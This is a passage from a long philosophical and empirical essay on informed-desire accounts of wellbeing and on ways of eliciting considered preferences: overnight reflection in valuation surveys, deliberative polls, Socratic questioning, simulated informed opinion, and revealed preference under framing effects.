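If she averages the ratings, the house wins by 6.5 to 6. If she rates each life with the tastes she would have while living it, her son's town wins by 9 to 7. If each set of tastes gets one vote, the result is a tie. She knows every relevant fact about the two lives, but those facts don't determine which rule to use. She could judge with the tastes she has now, but she lived both lives because she didn't trust her present view of them.

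Defenders' simplest reply is that the critics haven't proved their case. Norlin points out that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. An advisor with far greater powers than ours might hold both lives in mind, just as a good novelist can understand two characters who could never understand each other. But this reply addresses only whether the advisor could understand both lives, since a novelist doesn't have to decide which character's life to lead.

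As a second reply, Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean only what the person herself is capable of knowing, and that Rosati might accept a theory of this kind. Ana then wouldn't have to take in lives she couldn't comprehend. But this limit would also bring back some of the ignorance that full information was meant to remove, because the advisor of a person with little capacity for sympathy couldn't see the value of sympathy.

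Railton responds by breaking the large change into small ones. We can often say with some confidence what a person would want if one belief changed. Lonnie, for example, would stop wanting to act on his craving if he learnt what milk would do to him. A long series of such steps might lead from A to A+, though Railton admits it is a big "if" whether the order of the steps makes no difference in the end. He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying all of someone's beliefs might largely determine their desires. This seems plausible for beliefs about dehydration, but much less so for Ana's two lives, where the disagreement is between two sets of tastes that go with the same beliefs.

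Sobel describes how Chris Heathwood and Eden Lin avoid the need for a single mind to appreciate both lives. They assess each life separately, by how far it satisfies the desires the person has in it and how strong those desires are. If life near her son would satisfy desires with a total strength of 40 and frustrate others with a total strength of 10, we might give it a score of 30. We would score life in the house the same way, and the life with the higher score is better for her. But this method assumes that a desire of strength 10 in one life equals a desire of strength 10 in the other, although the woman would be quite different in each. In a paper that Rosati cites, Gibbard defends an older view, which he finds in Sidgwick among others, that comparing how well things go for different people is no harder than comparing different possible lives of the same person. If he is right, assessing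 the lives separately makes the advisor unnecessary but doesn't solve the problem of finding a common scale.

All these difficulties are greatest when the options would change the person. If both of Ana's sets of tastes favoured the same life, there would be little reason to doubt the result, and many everyday choices will not change her tastes.

### When vivid facts mislead

Brandt assumed that a desire that fades when someone pictures the facts clearly is a worse guide than one that doesn't. Gibbard thought of exceptions. A man enjoys dining with friends, but if he vividly pictured everyone's digestion, he would be too disgusted to eat in company. An honest official who turns down bribes might give in if he dwelt on everything the money could buy. In both cases, true thoughts seem to make the person's desires worse.

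An ideal advisor handles the dinner case quite well. However disgusted he is, he knows that his actual self won't be thinking about intestines at dinner, so he can advise him to go and enjoy it. Brandt's test doesn't allow this, since it depends on which of the man's desires survive the exposure.

The official is a harder case. A defender could say that the official must also picture, just as vividly, the people his dishonesty would harm. That may restore his honesty, but it may not, because a new car is easier to picture than a slightly worse public service. Railton could instead accept that the money might be good for the official and add that taking it would still be wrong. He says something similar about people whose make-up gives them an interest in repulsive things. He would rather call such ends morally or aesthetically bad than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good.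 This answer is consistent and fits a theory that covers only what benefits the person, but it would not help someone who hoped that informed desires would settle what the official ought to do.

David Velleman's objection, in a 1988 paper on Brandt, applies to all information. The same fact can be vivid in more than one form, and each form can affect what people want differently. Ana could take in the cost of heating her house as a column of figures or as a picture of herself wearing a coat in the kitchen in January. The doctor who quoted a death rate instead of a survival rate relied on the same effect. An instruction to present the facts as vividly as possible therefore doesn't specify which form to use.

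The natural reply is to present the information in every form and count only the desires that stay the same. If Ana wants to stay whether she thinks of the figures or the cold kitchen, the choice of form doesn't matter. If her answer changes, the theory leaves open whether staying is good for her. A defender may accept that, but then he can't claim that full information determines what is good for each person.

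### Why listen to someone so different?

People might not care what their ideal advisor wants, even if that advisor is perfectly coherent. Norlin summarises Rosati's argument with the example of a woman who upsets her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her ideal advisor has to feel empathy to know what this is like for them, but she has none herself. She may care no more about her advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self who is obsessed with it. Murphy (1999) compares the objection to a familiar complaint against Rawls, that an agreement between imaginary people doesn't bind real ones. He also quotes Sobel's remark that the limits which full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Joe Carlsmith later imagined an idealised self the size of a galaxy, whose opinion of one's plans is even easier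 to dismiss.

A theorist could respond by dropping the requirement that a person's good should interest her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why few want to do this. If what is good for someone needn't connect with anything that motivates her, it's unclear why she should pursue it, and giving her a general desire for her own good only raises the question of why she should have that desire. Loeb thinks people want a theory of the good to connect with the person's motivations and to reflect the best available knowledge. He doubts that any single theory can do both. The ideal advisor illustrates the difficulty, because learning more makes him better placed to judge but also less like the person he advises.

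Railton replies that people do care what their fully informed selves would think. Someone who wants a thing but wonders whether it would be good for her usually suspects that she has missed something. If she became convinced that she would reject it once she knew everything, she would normally take this as a reason not to act on the want, although the want might persist. Norlin calls this an empirical question, and nobody seems to have tested it with advisors as remote as A+. Shemmer reports that Rosati herself has doubts about the objection. She allows that the informed self needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as its standpoint addresses the concerns that made someone look for a wider view.

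Rosati also argued that full-information theories identify people with their present motivations, even though people can have ideals that conflict with those motivations. An impatient woman, for example, may wish she were kind. Beaulieu replied in a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that the woman's ideals are also part of her motivational system, so her informed self can take them into account. This seems right, but her informed self, knowing that she is impatient and wants to be kind, would still have to decide how much each should count.

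### Ana with all the facts

Some of Ana's uncertainty would disappear if she had full information. Suppose she said "no" after her hospital stay because she wrongly believed there was no clinic near her son. The informed Ana wouldn't count that against moving. She would also know exactly how dangerous the stairs are, how often her son would visit in either case, and whether she has been exaggerating how lonely his town would be. Mistakes about such facts are like Lonnie's mistake about the milk, and people with very different values would agree about correcting them.

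Full information would remove Ana's guilt about living far from her grandchildren only if the guilt rested on a false belief, perhaps that the children were unhappy without her. If she knows that they are happy and still feels that she has let them down, more facts won't remove the guilt, and her advisor may feel the same. The advisor can tell Ana how her dependent neighbour would manage without her and whether staying would be good for Ana herself, but not whether she owes it to the neighbour to stay, because she may have a duty to do something that isn't good for her.

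Each of the two lives would suit the woman Ana became by living it. Railton allows that an ideal advisor could find several sets of wants equally appealing, so a person could have more than one best option. After thinking about the house for a year, Ana answered that she was "unsure". She might still say so if she knew everything, or she may not yet have imagined the noisy household well enough. Nobody could tell which from her answer alone.

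## Approximating the informed answer with real respondents

No real respondent is fully informed, but researchers can give people an extra day to decide, a weekend of discussion or a patient questioner, and see whether their answers change. Political scientists have also used survey data to estimate what people would say if they knew more, without asking them again.

### A night to think about the price

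Economists often want to know how much people would pay for something they can't yet buy, such as piped water in a town without it. An interviewer usually describes the thing, names a price and asks for an answer on the spot. In a 1992 survey about public water taps and private connections in Anambra State, Nigeria, Dale Whittington and colleagues had half of the respondents answer during the first visit and gave the others, who heard the same description, a night to think before answering.

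Cook, Jeuland and colleagues (2011), in *Giving stated preference respondents "time to think"*, review this survey and report four later ones they carried out between 2002 and 2006 in India, Vietnam, Mozambique and Bangladesh. The later surveys were about improved cholera and typhoid vaccines that people there could not yet buy. In Kolkata, interviewers described a vaccine to parents and reminded them that they had other things to spend money on. Some parents then heard a price, chosen at random from four between 10 and 500 rupees, and said whether they would pay it. The rest kept a card listing points to consider, such as their income and their risk of catching the disease, and answered the next day.

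| Place | What people were asked about | Average amount after a night to think |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | A public tap | About 37% lower |
| Nigeria | A private connection | About 32% lower |
| India, Vietnam, Mozambique, Bangladesh | A vaccine for themselves | About 41% lower |
| India, Mozambique, Bangladesh | Vaccines for the household | About 28% lower |
| Ghana | Sanitation | No robust difference |

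The 41% includes an odd estimate from Vietnam, where the statistical model put the average value of a cholera vaccine below zero. Without it, the figure is 36%. Many of the individual differences were not statistically significant, but nearly all were in the same direction.

There is some evidence that the later answers were also better thought out. *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines* (Cook, Whittington and colleagues, 2007) describes the Vietnamese survey in detail. In the city of Hue, 400 people each received six cards. Every card offered a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine or neither, at various prices and levels of protection. Some options appeared more than once, so the researchers could detect contradictions, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Of the 200 people who answered at once, 22 contradicted themselves, compared with 14 of the 200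 who had a night to think. We can recognise a contradiction as a fault without deciding how much a vaccine is worth. But about nine in ten people in both groups didn't contradict themselves, so contradictions can't explain much of the fall in price.

### Why the amounts fell

Giving a respondent a night to think changes several conditions at once. The interviewer leaves, which removes any wish to please him. The respondent may remember the rent, look something up, talk to her husband, or work out for the first time what she wants. If she had been trying to please the interviewer, that interfered with her first answer. If she had forgotten the rent, her first answer lacked information. If her husband has persuaded her, the second answer may be the couple's rather than hers. Cook and colleagues point out that this could be an advantage in a study of vaccines, since couples often make such decisions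 together. It would be a disadvantage in a study of what the wife herself thought.

Across the four vaccine surveys, people given extra time spent an average of 37 minutes thinking, and 69% consulted their spouse. Those who talked to someone wanted more vaccines, if anything, so family persuasion probably doesn't explain the fall. The wish to please the interviewer probably doesn't explain it either, judging by a survey about cleaner air in Douala, Cameroon. According to *The economic value of improved air quality in urban Africa*, time to think lowered the average amount people offered to pay by nearly a quarter, but letting them answer privately by ballot box raised it markedly. If people had been inflating their offers to impress the interviewer, privacy should have lowered them.

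Extra time may also make people surer of their answers, though the results are mixed. Svedsater (2007), in *Ambivalent statements in contingent valuation studies*, found that respondents were less ambivalent when they had considerable time to think about an environmental programme. In Kolkata, 86% of people with a night to think felt very certain about the cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of the others, but there was no such difference for the typhoid vaccine. *Mimicking Real-Life Decision Making in Health* reports a survey about disease risks and prevention in which 245 of the 267 people with extra time said they had used it, mostly to read the information provided. But people with and without extra time were very certain of their choices, so extra time could not have made them much surer.

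Economists welcome the lower amounts because they suspect that people promise more in surveys than they would really pay. The vaccine surveys couldn't confirm this because nobody could buy the vaccines. Researchers near Durban in South Africa could compare what people said with what they did. They asked 803 rural households about being paid to carry urine from a new type of toilet to a collection point, and gave 177 of them 24 hours to think. For a half-hour walk, those who answered at once wanted an estimated average of 1.71 rand in cash per 20-litre container, compared with 0.24 rand for those with time to think, although both estimates were imprecise.

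The researchers then offered real payments to 145 of the households. At 5 rand nobody took part, at 10 rand 48% did, and at 20 rand 74% did. Both groups had badly underestimated the payment they would want, and the group with time to think was further off. People could consider the money overnight, but few would have learnt what it was like to carry 20 kilos over rough ground in the heat. Time helps when respondents already have the relevant knowledge and only need to recall it. Ana could remember her neighbours overnight, but she wouldn't learn what her son's house is like on a winter afternoon.

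### Discussion and deliberative polls

Discussion can supply facts and arguments that respondents wouldn't think of alone. Cook and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Macmillan and colleagues in which people met in groups for about an hour, questioned a moderator and then stated privately how much they would pay. A week later they met and answered again. People interviewed once, alone, gave average amounts two to four times as high as those in the groups. More than a third of the group participants changed their answers during the week between meetings, so answers given at the end of a discussion may still change.

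The political scientist James Fishkin developed a larger version, the *deliberative poll*. The organisers recruit a sample that resembles the population, ask for its opinions, and send the participants briefing material. The participants then meet, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question panels of experts. Afterwards they answer the same questions again in a confidential questionnaire. They don't have to reach agreement. The result is meant to show what the public would think if it could consider the issues properly, so the intended respondent is a member of the public who has heard the arguments.

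In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy at a deliberative poll called America in One Room. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times but did not attend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live and work in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group's opinions changed much less.

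The control group makes it unlikely that news events caused the shifts, but it doesn't identify which part of the weekend caused them. Participants read the briefing, heard experts, met people unlike themselves and knew that the organisers were watching. As in Mallinson and Hatemi's study, it is hard to separate the effects of argument from those of social pressure. The confidential questionnaire helps, because a participant can disagree with her group without the others knowing. But it would not reveal whether she had come to agree with them because she wanted to be liked.

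The most common objection is that the organisers choose the briefing material. Policy experts from both parties checked the America in One Room material for balance, which guards against an obvious slant, but organisers still have to decide which considerations to include. Suppose a briefing about refugees has room for only some of the arguments. One version might cover the cost of school places and the taxes that refugees eventually pay, while another covers the danger they are fleeing and the strain on small towns. Both are accurate and give each side equal space, but the first is mainly about public money and the second about people's lives. Participants might well end up with different opinions depending on which they read.

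Organisers could test how much this matters by giving different balanced briefings to randomly chosen groups. If the groups ended up with the same opinions, the choice of briefing would be harmless in that case. Otherwise, the organisers, like Velleman's reader of vivid facts, would have several accurate presentations and no neutral way to choose between them. Participants can also raise points that the briefing left out, and a group that includes a refugee and a small-town teacher will probably hear about both the danger and the strain. This reduces the briefing's influence, though someone still has to choose the questions and the experts who answer them.

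### Asking people to reflect

A questioner can also try to get people to think more without giving them new facts. In 1958 the philosopher Benson Mates suggested a "Socratic questionnaire", in which the interviewer responds to an offhand answer with awkward cases and counterexamples to see whether the person sticks to it. Hansen, Francis and Greening tried a gentle version in *Socratic Questionnaires*. A research assistant chatted online with one participant at a time and asked for a judgement about each of several short scenarios. The assistant then asked for reasons, and finally mentioned that some people disagree and asked what the participant would say to them. Other participants answered the same questions in an ordinary survey.

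In one pair of scenarios, a nuclear plant was about to melt down, and the participant could save a town by killing one worker, either by releasing material into a chamber or by pushing the worker to his death. In another pair, a quiz contestant thinks she knows the capital of Tanzania. Participants said how long she would have to think before she knew the answer, with $1 at stake and with $1,000,000 at stake, in either order. In a third pair, participants said whether white plaster walls painted brown are brown, when someone wants a matching rug and when someone is checking for a poisonous kind of brown plaster.

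The first experiment compared 40 conversations, averaging 48 minutes, with 41 surveys. Only seven of the 40 participants revised an answer. In the first two experiments, people in the conversations seemed to think that the contestant needed more time, although in the first experiment this appeared only when Hansen and colleagues counted the revisions. But these people had been paid several times as much as the survey respondents and had signed up for a longer task. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, which used equal pay and the same advertisement for everyone. The combined data from all three experiments showed no effect of conversation on the answers about the walls or the contestant.

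Kneer and colleagues had found something similar in 2021. They made people wait, paid them for correct answers, asked them for reasons, or gave them puzzles that encourage analytical thinking, and none of these affected their judgements about philosophical cases. A few minutes of reflection may leave most people where they began. The assistant's challenge was also mild, since it mentioned that others disagreed but gave no argument for their view. Mates had wanted a much more persistent challenge.

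The conversations did show that people were often answering a slightly different question. One participant found it easier to sacrifice the foreman because she had imagined him as a bad person. Others assumed that the man who called his walls brown didn't know about the white plaster, though the scenario never said so. In the first experiment, 14 of the 40 participants altered the wall scenarios in ways like this. In the notation A(q, p, s), the questioner had fixed q on paper, but the respondent had replaced it with another question. Reflecting on a different question doesn't improve the answer to the original one, so a questioner who wants to know what Ana thinks about moving should first find out what she imagines the move to involve. She might be picturing a room in her son's house when he means a flat down the road.

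Reflection may change little because most first answers are already considered ones, though a study of professional philosophers makes this hard to believe for at least some answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, used "trolley" cases, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one death. Throwing a switch usually seems more acceptable than pushing a man into the trolley's path. Philosophers who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike than those who read about the switch first. Their choice between medical programmes also depended on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost.

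Some of the philosophers had to wait before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The effects of order and wording were no smaller for them, or for philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on that issue. This is stronger evidence of reflection's limits than a failure to change people's minds would be, because the order of two cases has no bearing on whether pushing a man is wrong, yet reflection didn't remove its influence. But a short wait with an instruction to think is much less thorough than a careful seminar, and the result covers only a few familiar puzzles.

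Developers who train AI systems on human judgements have a practical reason to draw out considered ones. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a program in which people discuss their preferences with a language model. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent gather apples in a field divided into orchards with different owners. They commented on a few examples, saying whether the agent had behaved respectfully and why. The language model listed features that seemed to matter to them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and others they might consider. Participants replied, and could start again if their view had changed. The program then prompted them to comment on an example that it could not easily classify.

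Afterwards, each participant judged 50 more scenes. The program predicted those judgements with 68% average accuracy, compared with 59% for a similar program that collected comments on examples but held no reflective conversation. (The measure weights respectful and disrespectful scenes equally, so guessing scores about 50%.) In a second study, nine participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the two programs' accuracies were 65% and 53% respectively.

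Blair and colleagues take these gains as evidence that reflection helps people express what they value, but the program may also have influenced participants' judgements. Participants judged the 50 scenes after the conversation, and several said in interviews that the program's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. If the program suggests that collecting rubbish is respectful and a participant adopts the idea, the program can predict her later judgements better because it helped to form them. The comparison program had to predict the same judgements without having taken part in that conversation. The accuracy figures don't separate better expression from influence, and the gain may partly reflect each.

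Some influence is unavoidable, because a conversation without suggestions would give people little to reflect on. A researcher could have participants judge a set of scenes both before and after the conversation, and randomly vary which features the program suggests. If people who heard different suggestions ended up with the same idea of respect, the suggestions would have helped them find a view that didn't depend on the program. But if each group adopted whatever the program suggested, each script would have produced a different intended respondent.

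### Simulating informed opinion

Political scientists have tried to estimate informed opinion without informing anyone. Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections in *Uninformed Votes* (1996), and Scott Althaus applied the approach to opinions about policy, most fully in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). They start with a large survey that records what people think, how much they know about politics, and their background, such as their age, income, education and religion. They then fit a model of the following kind:

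P(support) = σ(a + bx + ck + dxk)

Here σ turns a number into a probability, as in the model of tired raters. The variable x stands for a person's background, and k for their knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term lets the effect of knowledge depend on background. For example, knowledge may make farmers more favourable to a trade agreement and factory workers less so. The researchers then set k to 1 for everyone, leave x as it is, and average the predicted probabilities. The result is an estimate of what the same population would think if everyone knew as much as its best-informed members.

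Suppose a town is voting on a new bypass, and its residents fall into two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the group that is informed | 20% | 50% |
| Support among the informed | 70% | 30% |
| Support among the uninformed | 40% | 50% |

In Group A, actual support is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46%. In Group B it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40%. Support in the whole town is therefore 0.6 × 46 + 0.4 × 40 = 43.6%, and the bypass loses. To simulate informed opinion, we assume that each group as a whole supports the bypass at the same rate as its informed members. Support in the town is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54%, and the bypass wins.

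Polling only the residents who are already informed would be simpler, but it gives a different answer. Informed members of Group A make up 12% of the town and informed members of Group B make up 20%, so support among informed residents is (12 × 70 + 20 × 30) / 32 = 45%. Group A makes up 60% of all residents but less than 38% of the informed ones, so the poll mostly reflects Group B's views. The simulation weights each group by its real size, which is its main advantage over asking experts or well-read volunteers.

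Bartels applied the method to the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that sitting presidents did about five percentage points better, and Democratic candidates nearly two points better, than they would have if all voters had been fully informed. Individual voters' mistakes therefore did not fully cancel out, though some defenders of public opinion had hoped they would.

The simulation assumes that informed and uninformed people hold different opinions because of what they know. In the example, informed members of Group A may favour the bypass because they have read about it. Or they may commute by car and have read about the bypass because they already wanted it. In that case, teaching the uninformed members the same facts would have little effect on their opinions. A researcher can add commuting to the background variables if the survey asked about it, but any survey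 will miss some differences.

If knowledge causes only half of each gap in support for the bypass, informing the uninformed members of Group A would raise their support from 40% to 55%, and informing those in Group B would lower theirs from 50% to 40%. Support in the town would then be 48.8%, so the bypass would still lose. It would win a majority only if knowledge accounted for more than about 62% of each gap. We can't tell from the survey alone whether it does. We could find out with an experiment that taught the facts to a random half of the uninformed residents, but we would lose the convenience of not having to inform anyone.

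The researcher also has to decide which facts count as knowledge. Bartels relied on interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed, and Althaus on quizzes about politics in general, with questions such as which party controls Congress. People who do well on such quizzes probably know more about particular policies too, but the quizzes don't test this directly. For the bypass, a quiz about traffic and costs would identify a different set of informed residents than a quiz about which houses and woods the road would destroy. If the two groups disagreed about the road, the simulation would give a different version of informed opinion for each quiz. Combining the quizzes doesn't solve this, because the researcher still has to decide how many questions to ask about each topic.

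Even a perfect simulation falls well short of full information. A person who scores 100% on a quiz about the bypass may have no idea what it is like to live beside one. The method also estimates proportions, not individual answers. If Ana lived in the town and was an uninformed member of Group A, the model would give her a 70% chance of supporting the road once she knew the facts. A council might find that estimate useful for planning, but Ana could not learn from it whether she would be among the 70% or the 30%.

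## Recovering a preference from conflicting choices

Ana's past choices might show what she wants, without anyone having to imagine an informed version of her or estimate her view from other people's. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. If a woman takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same price, they say her choice reveals a preference for tea. The inference is simple as long as she keeps taking tea. But if she takes tea from one menu and coffee from another that lists the same drinks in a different order, her choices reveal opposite preferences, and economists disagree about what they can still infer.

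### Choices that never conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) infers a preference only where a person's choices are consistent and leaves the rest undecided. It describes a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that a planner acting for her would treat as irrelevant. Examples are the order of the options, the moment of choosing, and the default, which is what happens if she does nothing. In the notation A(q, p, s), the options are part of the question q and the ancillary condition is part of the state s.

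If C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation, then x is unambiguously better than y when

y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in which both x and y are available.

Suppose Ana's son finds her a flat near his home and also offers her a room in his home. If the move to the flat will go ahead unless she cancels it, she lets it go ahead. If she has to call the agent to arrange the move, she never calls and stays in her own house. She turns down the room every time. Her house and the flat are therefore both unambiguously better for her than the room, because she never takes the room when she could have either of them. But she has chosen the flat over her house in one case and her house over the flat in the other, so neither of those is unambiguously better.

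The relation can't contain a cycle. If tea were unambiguously better than coffee, coffee than juice, and juice than tea, someone offered all three could choose none of them, because something unambiguously better would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something. They also prove that the relation never ranks what a person picks from a set below something else in it. Any other relation with this property makes no comparisons that theirs doesn't make.

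Respecting choice in this way leaves some options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leaves with nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that strawberry is best for him, because he takes it when the decision is easy, or that taking nothing is best, because he chose that from the widest range. His choices support both views, so the relation doesn't rank strawberry jam against taking nothing.

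We also have to decide what counts as part of an option. A worker who plans to eat fruit next week but takes chocolate on the day seems to contradict himself. Treating "chocolate chosen on the day" and "chocolate chosen a week ahead" as different options would remove the contradiction, but a planner choosing for him would then be offering a third option, "chocolate chosen by the planner", and could not use his own choices as a guide to it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore suggest asking what would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option, while when the worker chooses belongs to the ancillary condition.

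The test is harder to apply to the presence of Ana's son in the room. If his presence only makes it awkward to say no, it affects just the act of choosing. But if Ana values having agreed to the move in front of him, his presence is part of what she gets by saying yes. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will classify such cases differently, and they consider it an advantage of their framework that it shows where these disagreements begin.

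### Reasons to distrust a choice

We can rank more options by discarding some of the situations. The house becomes unambiguously better than the flat if we ignore everything Ana does when the move is the default, but the flat becomes better if we instead ignore what she does when staying is the default. Since the ranking depends on which situations we discard, we need a reason for discarding them other than preferring the result.

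Ana could choose which of her choices should count, but that would be another choice made in a particular situation. If it conflicted with the others, she would need a further choice to decide whether it took priority, and Bernheim and Rangel see no natural place to stop. Favouring the option she chooses in the most situations doesn't work either, because an analyst can create as many situations as they like, for instance by varying the colour of the form. A person may also think best in a situation that rarely occurs.

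The reason Bernheim and Rangel find most convincing for disregarding one of the conflicting choices is that the person misunderstood the options. They imagine someone who chooses x when he hears both options described aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we will trust the choice of x. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road and get hit by a car coming from the right. Such a visitor thought the road was clear, so he didn't choose to risk his life. They call such a choice a mistake if it conflicts with choices the person makes when he has understood the situation. They would look for evidence of misunderstanding outside the choices themselves, for example in a test of what the person knew or in research on attention and memory.

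This rule would settle Ana's case if she had let the move go ahead because she wrongly believed that cancelling would cost her a large fee, but not if she understood everything and didn't call. It also doesn't settle the conflict between fruit and chocolate, because the worker knows what both are. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't resolve that conflict.

When a person has severe dementia, nearly all of her choices may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel suggest replacing them with the choices of people whose thinking is sound but who are similar in other ways, such as what they enjoy. For Margo, the cheerful woman whose earlier directive refused treatment, the analyst would have to decide who is similar. Someone who shares her present pleasures would probably take the antibiotics, but the person most like her in other respects may be her earlier self, who refused them.

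### When each person chooses only once

Bernheim and Rangel's method requires data on what the same person would do in several situations, but most records show only one choice per person. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) developed a way to work with such records. Suppose that 40% of a firm's employees enrol in its pension plan when they have to opt in, while 90% of a similar group stay enrolled when the firm enrols them automatically and lets them opt out.

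Anyone who takes the trouble to opt in would presumably also have stayed in if enrolment had been automatic. So 40% of employees would enrol under either default. By the same reasoning, the 10% who opt out when enrolment is automatic would not have opted in.

| Type of employee | Share | If they must opt in | If they must opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrols | 40% | Enrols | Enrols |
| Never enrols | 10% | Doesn't enrol | Doesn't enrol |
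| Follows the default | 50% | Doesn't enrol | Enrols |

Half of the employees therefore choose consistently. If e₀ is the share who enrol when they must opt in, and e₁ the share who enrol when they must opt out, the proportion of consistent employees who prefer enrolment is

e₀ / (e₀ + 1 − e₁) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

Goldin and Reck get this result without knowing which individuals are consistent. They rely on four assumptions:

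1. The default doesn't affect which outcome an employee prefers.
2. The employees who face one default are like those who face the other, as they would be if the firm had assigned them at random.
3. An employee who would choose the same thing under both defaults prefers what she chooses.
4. Nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is.

Each of these assumptions can fail. Employees might take the default as advice from their employer and come to prefer it. The third assumption fails if some people never enrol only because they give too much weight to money they can spend now. They choose consistently because they make the same mistake under both defaults, and the method counts that mistake as a preference. If the fourth assumption fails, some of the people who seem consistent are contrarians. In the example, up to 10% of employees could be contrarians, in which case as few as 30% of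 the workforce might prefer enrolment. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority could even pick one option under both defaults when most people prefer the other. If 55% enrolled when they had to opt in and 60% when they had to opt out, up to 40% might be contrarians, and as few as 15% might prefer to enrol.

The fourth assumption seems safe enough for pensions. It matters less than the fact that the figures don't show what the other half of employees, those who follow the default, prefer. The share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment could be anywhere from 40%, if none of these employees prefers it, to 90%, if they all do.

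Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment in April 1998. Enrolment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on assumptions about the other employees.

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment |
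|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They prefer enrolment no more often than consistent employees do | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees in general | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race | About 75% |
| They follow the default because too little is at stake for them to make a decision worth the effort | 69.2% |

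The firm's data give some reason to doubt the third row. In demographic groups with more consistent employees, a larger proportion of the consistent ones preferred enrolment, which suggests that employees who follow the default are less likely to prefer enrolment than consistent ones. The fourth row adjusts for this by comparing people with the same background, much as the simulations of informed opinion do, and has the same weakness. Two employees of the same age and income may differ in how long they expect to stay, which matters because anyone who left this firm within two years lost the employer's contributions.

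Researchers could learn more by making it easier to decide. Suppose the firm with 40% and 90% enrolment introduces a shorter form, and the figures become 50% and 80%. The share of employees who are consistent rises from 50% to 70%. Half of the newly consistent employees prefer enrolment, compared with 80% of those who were consistent before. Researchers can therefore learn something about people who used to follow the default, as long as the shorter form didn't change anyone's preference. But 30% of employees still follow the default, and their preferences may differ from those of both other groups.

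Averaging the results under the two defaults gives a misleading figure of 65% in favour of the pension. Goldin and Reck show why with the example of a referendum whose result depends on the wording. If officials randomly gave half the voters each wording, voters who followed the wording would split evenly and pull the result towards 50%. With the pension figures, a proposal that needed two-thirds of the vote would fail even though 80% of the voters with a consistent opinion supported it. Leaving out the voters who followed the wording makes sense if they have no preference that ought to count, but not if they have one and the wording hid it.

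### A rational agent inside the person

In cases like these, many economists assume that the person has a preference obscured by faulty reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the attempt to reconstruct it *preference purification*. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but the shell gives it bad information and carries out its decisions badly. Economists who purify preferences try to work out what the agent would have chosen without the shell.

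Infante and colleagues object that there may be no underlying preference to recover. They cite an experiment in which students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just been given the same mug, and could sell it back, valued it at $7.12. Being told that one already owns a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

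The main example used by Infante and colleagues is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, say that people choose badly when they lack attention, information, intelligence or self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of these limitations. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he can see that the cake's position is irrelevant. But he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and no rule of reasoning fixes how much each should count. He may feel drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making any error.

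The example is persuasive because SuperReasoner is an ideal advisor who doesn't face the problem of living several lives, and he still may not have an answer. The example doesn't show that he never has one. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Joe would also make a mistake if he took the cake without knowing that it contained nuts he was allergic to. Their critique applies to cases where every relevant fact is known and the preference still depends on the context.

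Another possible defence is that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists call System 2, and the shell is the fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system probably evolved later, to help the fast one when it runs into difficulty. A system with that history needn't be able to form a complete set of preferences by itself.

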